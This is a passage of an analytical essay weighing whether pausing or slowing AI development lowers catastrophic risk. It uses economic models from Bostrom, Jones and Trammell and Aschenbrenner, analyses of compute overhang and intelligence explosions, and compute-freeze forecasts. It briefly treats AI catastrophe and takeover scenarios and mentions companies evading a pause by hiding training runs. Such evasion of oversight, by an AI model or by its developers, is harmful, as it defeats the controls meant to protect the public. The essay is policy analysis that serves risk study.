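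Some outcomes could also be worse than death. One commenter feared that a few people might control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else for ever. Bostrom's models include only death or a successful launch, so they leave out this danger. Including it would favour waiting if delay made it less likely, but a long delay could make it more likely by concentrating power.

Other critics said Bostrom should have estimated the chance of extending life without superintelligence, through medicine or by preserving people's brains until doctors could revive them. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He doubted that brain preservation would become popular and noted that research on ageing has been slow, but gave no probability that either would succeed. The argument for hurrying is therefore incomplete, since the harm from waiting depends on how many people would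 die before another treatment arrived.

In the model, people who repeated the calculation every year would not postpone the launch for ever, because the threshold stays the same while safety work brings the risk closer to it each year. Bostrom thinks endless postponement could still happen in practice if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, or keep putting off a frightening decision.

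### When the benefit is economic growth

In a 2024 economic model by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it is used. The best length of time depends strongly on how much people still gain from extra income once they are rich.

Suppose, in a simplified model, that AI makes income grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner can stop using AI at any time and keep the income reached so far. A year of life at today's income is worth six times that income, and the planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the value of each later year.

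If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the best choice is to stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. In the second case, richer people have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth.

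Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. This agrees with Bostrom's results, because longer life remains valuable to people who already have plenty of money. The two models therefore differ more in what people would gain by risking extinction than in how bad extinction would be.

### What is a year of delay worth?

In Binder's model, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than m times the chance that a launch would go well. The table shows the reduction a year of delay must exceed when the current transition risk is 20%. The last two rows count the lives of people now alive, as Bostrom does.

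| Yearly cost of waiting | Fall in transition risk needed to justify a year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.008 points |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.08 points |
| 1% chance of extinction | 0.8 points |
| 0.8% of people die, as today | 0.6 points |
| 2.5% of people die, as Bostrom assumes | 1.9 points |

Someone who would delay for a year to gain 0.01 percentage points of safety therefore puts the background hazard at about 0.01% a year. A person who demands a full point must either think other dangers are about a hundred times greater or give much more weight to deaths during the delay. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work had the opposite emphasis from his present work. Counting all future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

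Estimates of how much a year of waiting would help vary just as widely. If safety work removes 10% of a 20% risk each year, the first year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. If the risk falls steadily from 50% to zero over 50 years, each year lowers it by one point. The survey-based simulation described earlier gave a net gain of about 0.1 points, after allowing for other disasters that could happen during the delay.

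For anyone mainly concerned with human extinction, a gain of one or two percentage points would justify the first year of delay, unless the background hazard is above 1% a year. For people who count only their own generation, a gain of one point is enough at today's death rate but not at the rate Bostrom assumes. A gross gain of 0.1 points would justify a delay only if the background hazard were below about 0.125% a year.

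## Can slower progress raise the total risk?

In the last section, waiting was harmful because of dangers other than AI. Slower progress can also raise the risk from technology itself. If the world has to pass through a dangerous period to reach a safe one, slower progress keeps it in danger for longer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build an economic model on this idea. They conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should often welcome technological progress, even when it is dangerous in the short run.

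### Time spent in danger

They begin by assuming that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Any level may include dangerous tools, such as ways to engineer viruses, and protective ones, such as vaccines. The hazard h(A) is the danger that remains when both exist. Technology passes through every level once, and the faster it advances, the less time it spends at each. So

total hazard = ∫ h(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

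and the chance of survival is e^(−total hazard). On a graph of the hazard over time, the total hazard is the area under the curve. Doubling the speed makes the curve half as wide without making it any higher, so the area halves.

Suppose a dangerous period lasts ten years, with a 2% risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. If the yearly risk stays the same but progress is half as fast, the period lasts 20 years and the chance falls to 67%. Doubling the speed instead shortens the period to five years and raises the chance to 90%.

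Faster progress can still look like a mistake for a long time. Suppose that ten years with a 0.5% yearly risk come before the dangerous stretch, and that technology is safe after it.

| Speed of progress | Survival after 10 years | Survival after 20 years | Survival in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Normal | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| Double | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Someone who looked only at the first 20 years would choose half speed, even though it carries the highest total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

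The example assumes that the danger ends. In general, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the total hazard is finite, so the hazard has to fall toward zero fast enough. The total is infinite if the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, but finite if it falls in proportion to 1/t². If the total is infinite, a temporary change in the speed of progress changes only when the catastrophe happens. A permanent speed-up, however, may make the hazard fall fast enough for the total to become finite.

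### Stopping for ever

If technology stops for good at a level with a positive hazard, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In the example above, for about the first 50 years, stopping at the start is safer than going on. After that, the chance of having survived after stopping drops below the 78% chance from going on, and it keeps falling.

Going back to an earlier stage of development would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* makes the same case for a general audience and warns that a world that stopped growing would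 remain at today's high level of risk.

### How dangerous is the present?

The downside of a long pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, depends on how high today's risk is. This point came up in a 2020 discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Aschenbrenner had posted on the EA Forum in 2019 under the username leopold.

A commenter called riceissa suspected that the risk would be low if people stopped inventing dangerous things. Toby Ord had put the risk from human causes at about 19% over the next hundred years. riceissa estimated that this would fall to between 0.3% and 4% without the dangers that depend on future technology. Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that even a 1% risk per century leads to extinction if it continues for enough centuries.

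Trammell then pointed out that Ord's figure covers the whole century, and that most of the risk comes from developments Ord expects later in it. As an illustration, he suggested that the hazard at the time of writing might be only 1% a century. He guessed that most of this came from existing nuclear weapons, climate instability and similar dangers, so stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

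On these figures, a permanent stop would eventually end in catastrophe, but a long pause would add little risk. The world could stand still for about 2,800 years before running the same 20% risk as it would by going through the coming century. A hundred-year pause would not raise the total risk if people used it to lower the later risk from 20% to about 19.4%. For a ten-year pause, a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough. Today's hazard plays the same role here as the background hazard in the previous section.

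The pause would add far more risk if AI has already made the present dangerous. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a ten-year pause would lower the total risk only if it cut the later risk from 20% to below 16%.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought the case for speed might fail if the hazard peaks very high, as it could for AI, and that humanity might now be at the foot of this "risk mountain". In the model, though, going through the dangerous period slowly is riskier than going through it quickly, however high the peak is. A high peak is a reason to wait before the hazard rises, if people can use the time to make the peak lower.

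### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

The main reason to doubt the time of perils is that it is unclear why more advanced technology should ever be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can be because richer societies buy more safety.

In their model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. A planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, for example by banning risky production or paying for systems that detect pandemics.

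1. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them. They give up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology.
2. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose.
3. Eventually they give up a growing share of what they could consume, and the hazard falls.

Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have found a similar pattern in models of pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity can then have a positive chance of surviving for ever, but only under two conditions. Society must be able to lower the hazard by keeping consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Each doubling of income must also add less to well-being than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

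In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises to a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Leaping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about 0.6.

The hazard also declines very slowly. With the paper's parameters, it eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Riceissa noticed that the graphs in the early draft covered hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Alex HT replied that faster growth could shorten the timescale, but agreed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth may never come.

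Very slow growth can be as fatal as no growth. With the same parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grew by a fixed amount each year, society would not get rich fast enough to keep the total hazard finite.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change of priorities a "pivot to safety" and finds it consistent with data, including on the use of health services. But health care mostly benefits the person who pays for it, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

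This was Carl Shulman's main objection, which another commenter quoted in the forum discussion. He said that treating safety policy as a single choice by the whole world amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that chose in this way would have no nuclear weapons, because it would spend nothing on bombing itself. Real governments build them because they fear being conquered, and that fear doesn't disappear as they get richer. He expected the same pressure to make companies and countries take risks with AI.

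Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They argue that slower progress would reduce the total risk only if policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. With AI, competition between companies and between countries might be such a failure.

In the abstract of their revised version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises the total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Progress could still be too fast if it exceeds that rate.

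### Slowing one technology and not the others

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about speed applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. It doesn't go as far as the headline of *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about their work, which calls faster AI "the solution to AI risk". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while holding back the engineering of viruses may well do more for safety than changing the pace of all research. They also say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since progress lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

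A pause in building more capable AI, with safety research continuing, is a change to one technology. Their own counterexample shows how different the result can then be. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective policies and tools improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves:

hazard = technology × 1/(1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). The total hazard over all time is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more. The table uses this formula with a starting hazard of 5% a year.

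| Growth of technology (k) | Total hazard | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stops) | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

In this case, faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero, and stopping technology forever is the safest choice. A permanent stop isn't fatal because the hazard keeps falling afterward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about stagnation therefore depends on safety progress stopping too.

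### Danger from the advance itself

The danger may also come from making new technology rather than from having it. Riceissa compared the choice of speed to whether a person gets wetter by walking or running through the rain. Running helps in ordinary rain because it means less time outside. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, the person would hit the same number at any speed.

The motionless drops correspond to transition risk. If each new AI system carries its own risk when developers first switch it on, building the same ten systems in five years instead of ten doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Two models by Charles Jones, including the AI model from the previous section, work this way.

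In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard can rise by more or less than this when progress speeds up. The table applies their formula to a period that, at the normal speed of progress, lasts ten years and has a yearly hazard of 2%.

| Effect of doubling the speed on the yearly hazard | Survival at half speed | At normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67% | 82% | 90% |
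| Doubles | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Triples | 88% | 82% | 74% |

Doubling the pace of AI development might more than double the hazard if developers had too little time to understand one system before building the next. It might less than double the hazard if one safety measure protected against several systems at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many risky experiments are going on. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

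Faster progress is more likely to lower the total risk under good policy, because people who face several dangers at once have more reason to pay for protection. With the parameters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a brief speed-up lowers the total risk even if doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard many times over, provided society is already giving up consumption for safety. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the same protection covers every new technology. They conclude only that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk.

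If all the danger comes from new advances, stopping completely before the dangerous ones avoids them, but if progress only slows, people still face every one of them.

### What makes safety advance?

Whether slower AI progress raises the total risk depends largely on what drives progress in safety.

Progress on AI safety may depend more on how much time passes than on economic growth. Riceissa cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give people more time to catch up on safe AI. He also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that more computing power helps unsafe AI more than safe AI, and that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people.

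Alternatively, researchers may be able to solve safety problems only once they have the systems that cause them. In that case, slowing technology would also slow progress on safety.

These two possibilities lead to opposite advice. Suppose the hazard without any safety work would be 0.1% a year for ten years and 5% a year for the next ten, after which technology is safe. At normal speed, safety work halves the hazard every five years. In the calendar case, it still halves the hazard every five years if technology advances at a different speed. In the technology case, the same safety methods are developed by the time technology reaches a given level, whatever the speed.

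| Speed of progress | Survival if safety follows the calendar | Survival if safety follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 97% | 86% |
| Normal | 93% | 93% |
| Double | 91% | 96% |

Since the two cases are identical at normal speed, experience at that speed can't show which of them is true.

Alex HT replied to Wei Dai that the effort people put into safety matters, not the time they have available for it. A poor and reckless society might waste the extra years that slower progress gives it. Governments and companies can change how much effort goes into safety. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* noted that people could also give safety a larger share of resources without slowing growth.

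In Gan's model of AI regulation, a rule that prolongs the dangerous period can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on whether safety research works. The rule reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer operating dangerous systems. Under ten other sets of assumptions about safety research, versions of the rule lower the chance by 15 to 71 points.

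A slowdown can help even if safety work slows somewhat too. In the example above, halving the speed of technology raises the chance of survival as long as yearly progress on safety stays above about 70% of its usual rate. If safety progress also falls by half, the chance of survival drops from 93% to 86%.

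## Does a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

In most of the examples so far, a pause delays every later AI system by the full length of the pause. This may overstate the delay. While companies hold off on training stronger systems, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers could start using all the new chips and methods at once.

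This stored potential is usually called overhang. Compute overhang is computing power that becomes available during a pause and that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. Algorithmic overhang is better methods, found during the pause, that raise capability as soon as large training runs resume. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to.

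Critics of pausing use the idea to support three different claims:

- A pause buys less time than its length, because developers partly catch up afterwards.
- A pause makes the restart more dangerous, because capability rises faster than people can adapt.
- A pause does more harm than good.

If progress speeds up after a three-year pause, the pause might delay dangerous AI by only 18 months, but that is still a delay. To show that the pause does harm, a critic also has to show that the faster progress afterward reduces safety by more than the delay increases it.

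### How much of the delay is left

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose it normally grows tenfold a year, and governments then stop all large training runs for three years. During the pause, the supply of chips available for a single run grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the methods double in efficiency each year. The effective compute that developers could use if allowed therefore triples each year.

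1. After three years, developers could train a system with 27 times as much effective compute as before the pause.
2. At the normal pace, a 27-fold increase takes log 27/log 10 years, or 1.4 years.
3. If developers can make the whole jump at once, it takes back 1.4 of the three years and leaves a delay of 1.6.

In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor G each year and the usable amount grows by a factor g during the pause,

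net delay = length of pause × (1 − log g/log G)

| Yearly growth during a three-year pause | Jump at the restart | Delay taken back | Delay left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 3 years |
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 5-fold | 125-fold | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 10-fold, as normal | 1,000-fold | 3 years | 0 |

The delay from a pause disappears only if chips and methods both improve as fast as they would have without it, and developers lose nothing by skipping the steps in between. A pause could make dangerous AI arrive sooner only if it made chips or methods improve faster than normal.

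Even a very large jump after a pause may only make up for the delay. Suppose that during a three-year pause chips become 64 times better, methods become 64 times more efficient and companies become willing to spend eight times as much. Together these would allow a training run about 32,000 times larger when the pause ends. The same rates of growth without a pause would also allow a run that large after three years, so AI would be no further along than if nobody had paused.

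The formula understates the benefit of the pause if dangerous AI was already close. If dangerous AI needed only ten times today's effective compute, it would have arrived after one year without the pause. With the three-year pause, it can't arrive until the restart, so people gain two years instead of the formula's 1.6. However, the first system after the restart could have 2.7 times the effective compute needed for dangerous AI.

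### Less time with the stronger systems

A longer wait doesn't necessarily make people safer. Like Bostrom, Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable for safety shortly before dangerous AI arrives. He adds that researchers will know more by then about what dangerous models look like, and governments may be more willing to act. A sudden jump in capability after a pause would shorten this period.

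Suppose the dangerous level needs 100 times today's effective compute, so that developers would normally reach it in two years.

| | Years until the dangerous level | Years spent with stronger and stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 2 |
| Three-year pause, 27-fold jump at once | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Three-year pause, 27-fold growth in the first year after it | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Three-year pause, no jump | 5 | 2 |

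With an immediate jump, researchers gain three years of work on today's systems and lose 1.4 years of work on stronger ones. The final system is safer if a year of work during the pause contributes more than 48% as much to safety as a year of work on the stronger systems. If the jump takes a year, the threshold is 14%. With an immediate jump, the threshold equals log g/log G, so it doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts, as long as the jump falls short of the dangerous level.

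Defenders of a pause therefore question how quickly developers could use up an overhang. Many people who stress the value of the final stretch also expect it to be short, perhaps a year or two. If developers need just as long to use up the overhang, the pause doesn't reduce the time anyone has with the stronger systems. The objection holds only if developers can use up the overhang within months.

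### What decides whether there is a jump?

Stein-Perlman lists four questions:

1. After a pause, does a company catch up to where it would have been, or does it only resume its old rate of progress?
2. Does the restriction end suddenly or gradually, and can companies evade it?
3. How much does progress in AI speed up further progress?
4. How bad is progress that comes late but fast?

He expects the truth about catching up to lie somewhere between the two extremes. A company learns from each training run how to do a larger one. For example, he says, a run that uses 10^28 computing operations would go better if the company had done one a tenth as large the year before. A company that skips the smaller run may waste part of the larger one.

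AI progress also leads to further progress. New systems speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and generate useful data. A pause interrupts all of this, so Stein-Perlman considers full catch-up even less realistic than the simple picture of skipped training runs suggests. However, frightening new capabilities can also slow progress by leading governments or companies to hold back.

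How the restriction ends matters just as much. If it never ends and nobody can evade it, an overhang makes no difference, because developers never get to use it. But a law may expire, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. Companies may also move to a country without such a law, or hide their training runs. Hiding becomes easier as chips improve, because inspectors have to watch more places that could hold the same amount of computing power.

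Training also takes time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers who restart with a run of several months would give everyone else that long to prepare. They could finish sooner by using more chips, but then they would be using the overhang for speed instead of for a larger system.

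The AI Futures Project made a related correction to its forecasting model in 2026. New methods improve a system only after developers have trained it with them. Allowing for this made very fast jumps less likely in the model.

### Speed and numbers at the restart

The most detailed recent warning about overhang concerns Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China agree to slow AI down because superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. They hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep adding computing power.

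In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates sharply.

1. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.
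2. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
3. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster.
4. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Less than a day is probably too extreme, since it leaves little room for training runs or other steps that take a minimum amount of time. But even an explosion lasting several weeks would give governments very little chance to respond.

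Davidson also worries that over the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and know-how to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have a reason to break the agreement first, if only because it feared that someone else would. Even an ordinary pause can let more developers catch up. Stein-Perlman notes that a cap on training runs uses up the leading company's lead, because rivals can keep advancing until they reach the cap. Without that lead, the company has less time to stop for safety tests after the pause ends.

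Whether this makes the plan harmful depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the agreement has a 30% chance of collapsing, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% if it collapses and 5% if it holds. The overall risk is then 21.5%. The plan would greatly reduce a risk of 75%, the figure the AI Futures Project gives in its example of development at full speed, but would more than double a risk of 10%. Davidson argues more generally that a faster explosion can't make things much worse if catastrophe is nearly certain anyway, but can do great damage if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether.

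### Would the chips keep coming?

A compute overhang can build up only if someone keeps paying for more and better chips. AI companies are among the chipmakers' largest customers. If they could no longer train larger systems, they might order fewer chips, and chipmakers might spend less on research and new factories. Investors might also put less money into data centres, and fewer students might enter the field. In the three-year example, stopping the growth in chips would cut the jump from 27-fold to eightfold and raise the remaining delay from 1.6 years to 2.1.

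Sceptics reply that chipmakers have other customers and that companies need chips to run existing AI systems as well as to train new ones. Chipmakers also plan years ahead, so a short pause might end before they cut back. And if physical limits on building factories hold back supply more than a lack of orders does, a moderate fall in demand may have little effect on supply.

The risk of a sudden jump therefore depends on the type of pause. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. This would keep revenue and demand for chips high, so a large compute overhang could build up. A pause that also stopped new data centres would avoid this, but it would cost the companies and their customers more.

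### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually store up progress, we should see this in other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in a database of 135 entries, mostly on changes in a technology's cost and output over time, and in 21 AI Impacts case studies of possible sudden jumps in progress. In all, he looked at several hundred graphs.

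He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, it did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, although it didn't quite reach the old trend, and then stalled again. Heninger points out that very little money went into these cars. With more at stake, someone might have built a jet car earlier and made progress smoother.

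Optical cables fit the expected pattern of a delay followed by a jump better, but the delay came from the technology itself. Engineers needed three improvements at once to make the next generation work, so it came late and brought a large gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each time physicists replaced a design that had reached its limits. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology and then allows it again.

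The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more productive and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less just after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden, large drop in price. He also notes that even people who want looser nuclear safety rules hope only to return to the building costs of the 1960s. They don't expect costs to drop at once to the level they would have reached by now if that decade's downward trend had continued.

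Heninger found no good example of overhang after an outside pause, and he offers three possible reasons. First, governments rarely lift restrictions completely. After scientists paused certain genetic experiments in 1974, for instance, strict guidelines replaced the ban. Second, a pause reduces the excitement that attracts investors and talented people, and the people may be slow to return. Third, the inputs may improve more slowly when an important customer stops buying.

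His search is better evidence against a full return to trend than against any jump at all. Few technologies in his data had gone through a long pause imposed from outside, so an overhang had few chances to appear. In the one case that came close to an overhang, an input kept improving for unrelated reasons, which is also what worries people about AI.

A commenter on AI Impacts objected that if computing power is the main obstacle for AI, it will keep getting cheaper during a pause. For many other technologies, the main obstacle is research on the technology itself, so progress stops when that research stops. Heninger's point about lost customers partly answers this objection, because AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, while carmakers chasing speed records bought almost no jet engines. He still thinks overhang is plausible and would be bad, but he thinks AI progress would more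 likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

### Racing ahead to avoid an overhang

Some people have drawn the more radical conclusion that developers should advance as fast as possible. They argue that if the most capable systems always needed a large part of the world's computing power, no single discovery could suddenly let thousands of them run at once. Capability would then rise gradually, and society would have time to adapt.

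Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that using all the available hardware would not keep progress smooth, because intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might be just capable enough to find far more efficient methods, and soon afterwards the same hardware could run a thousand systems more capable than the first. They think there is room for such gains because a data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses only as much power as a large light bulb.

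A similar jump can happen when training ends. If training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, the chips that trained it can immediately run a great many copies.

They also deny that a steady stream of stronger systems would teach people how to make AI safe. Developers grow these systems without knowing how to give them particular goals, and in their view growing more of them sooner doesn't solve that. Some safety research has to happen in sequence, so extra time would help it more than new models. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast. He then set out to build far more computing hardware, which would create the problem he had warned about.

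Altman's conduct doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but the point about thresholds does weaken it, because it means racing can't guarantee gradual progress. The same point counts against pauses that let chips accumulate, since a discovery that suddenly made existing chips far more useful would be more dangerous in a world with more of them.

### What happens if computing power stops growing?

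A government could instead limit computing power itself and keep the limit in place. There would then be no sudden jump from unused computing power, but developers could still advance through better methods. The length of the delay depends on how far those methods can progress without more chips.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model that forecasts AI milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the model's developers used it to simulate what would happen if computing power for both training and experiments stopped growing. The simulations use the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters.

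| Computing power stops growing | Automated coder | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, but one in 2029 delays it by only about a year. The later freeze still has considerable value because it postpones superintelligence by nearly four years, from mid-2031 to early 2035.

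The reason for the difference is that a freeze takes away growth but leaves developers with all the chips they already have.

1. Computing power for experiments has been growing about threefold a year, and the number of researchers about twofold.
2. In the model, ten times as much computing power for experiments adds as much as making the whole research effort about 2.5 times larger. Growth in computing power then accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.
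3. A freeze removes that 70%. Research continues at its current level at first, and the yearly improvement in methods only gradually sinks toward 30% of what it would have been. Over the first 12 years it averages about half.
4. Training runs no longer grow either, which removes about half of overall progress directly. Half of the remaining half is a quarter, so progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed.

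If the automated coder is only a year away, it arrives before most of this slowdown has taken effect. The result therefore depends heavily on when the coder was otherwise expected. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that forecast, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the coder, so the gain would probably be much closer to one year than to nine.

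The freeze runs also predate a substantial revision of the model. The original version relied on how quickly AI systems were becoming able to do longer coding tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capability, criticised it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as too sensitive to one assumption about that trend, which was only one of 33 parameters but could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which it gives the most weight, and another based on company revenue. All three methods predict similar dates. The newer version also simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes it better suited to testing limits on computing power.

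Computing power also matters a great deal in a much simpler model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that better methods come from experiments and that computing power limits the experiments. Under these assumptions, if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because both training and research slow down.

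They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028 even without a government limit. In that case, an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

To test the idea, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Capability rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, although it began to level off for the largest models. They don't treat this as decisive. Their model also assumes there will be no explosion in which AI researchers make rapid progress with the chips they already have. If such an explosion is possible, limits on computing power would delay progress less than they calculate.

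### How fast do methods improve?

How long a limit on chips delays AI progress depends on how quickly better methods can replace computing power. Estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year across the whole field, including its leaders, which they find consistent with earlier work by Ho and others. Other estimates of overall progress are nearer to sixfold a year. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing system falls once somebody has built it, and estimates of it run from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier because followers know what is possible, can copy methods and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

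Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year and a government freezes it. The table shows how much longer developers would need to reach a system that was five years away, and how long before someone could match today's best system with a hundredth of the compute.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Delay to a system five years away | Until 1% of the computing power is enough to match today's best |
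|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

The rates of 3 and 6 are right for the middle column, because under a freeze nobody has yet built the more advanced system for others to copy. The catch-up rates belong in the last column and matter most if developers build a dangerous system before the limit begins. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, a limit that only large data centres can break would stop protecting against copies of that system in less than two years. A limit therefore gives much more time if it begins before the dangerous system exists.

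The middle column also assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the usual rate. If their work depends on growing computing power, the delay is longer. Suppose chips and methods each contribute half of normal progress, and half of the improvement in methods depends on more computing power. A freeze would then leave progress at 25% of its normal speed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario puts the dependent share at about 90%, which would leave 5%. A freeze slows the improvement in methods this way only if it covers experiments as well as the largest training runs. A cap only on single runs would let companies use their growing stock of chips to search for better methods, which would add to the algorithmic overhang.

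### Pauses that store up less

Stopping the growth in chips while letting software improve slowly could limit the overhang, and Davidson leans toward this approach for the early years. If the agreement collapsed, having fewer chips would slow an intelligence explosion, and developers could not quickly make up the shortfall because chip factories take years to build. Fewer new software methods would build up unused, because developers would keep putting them to use.

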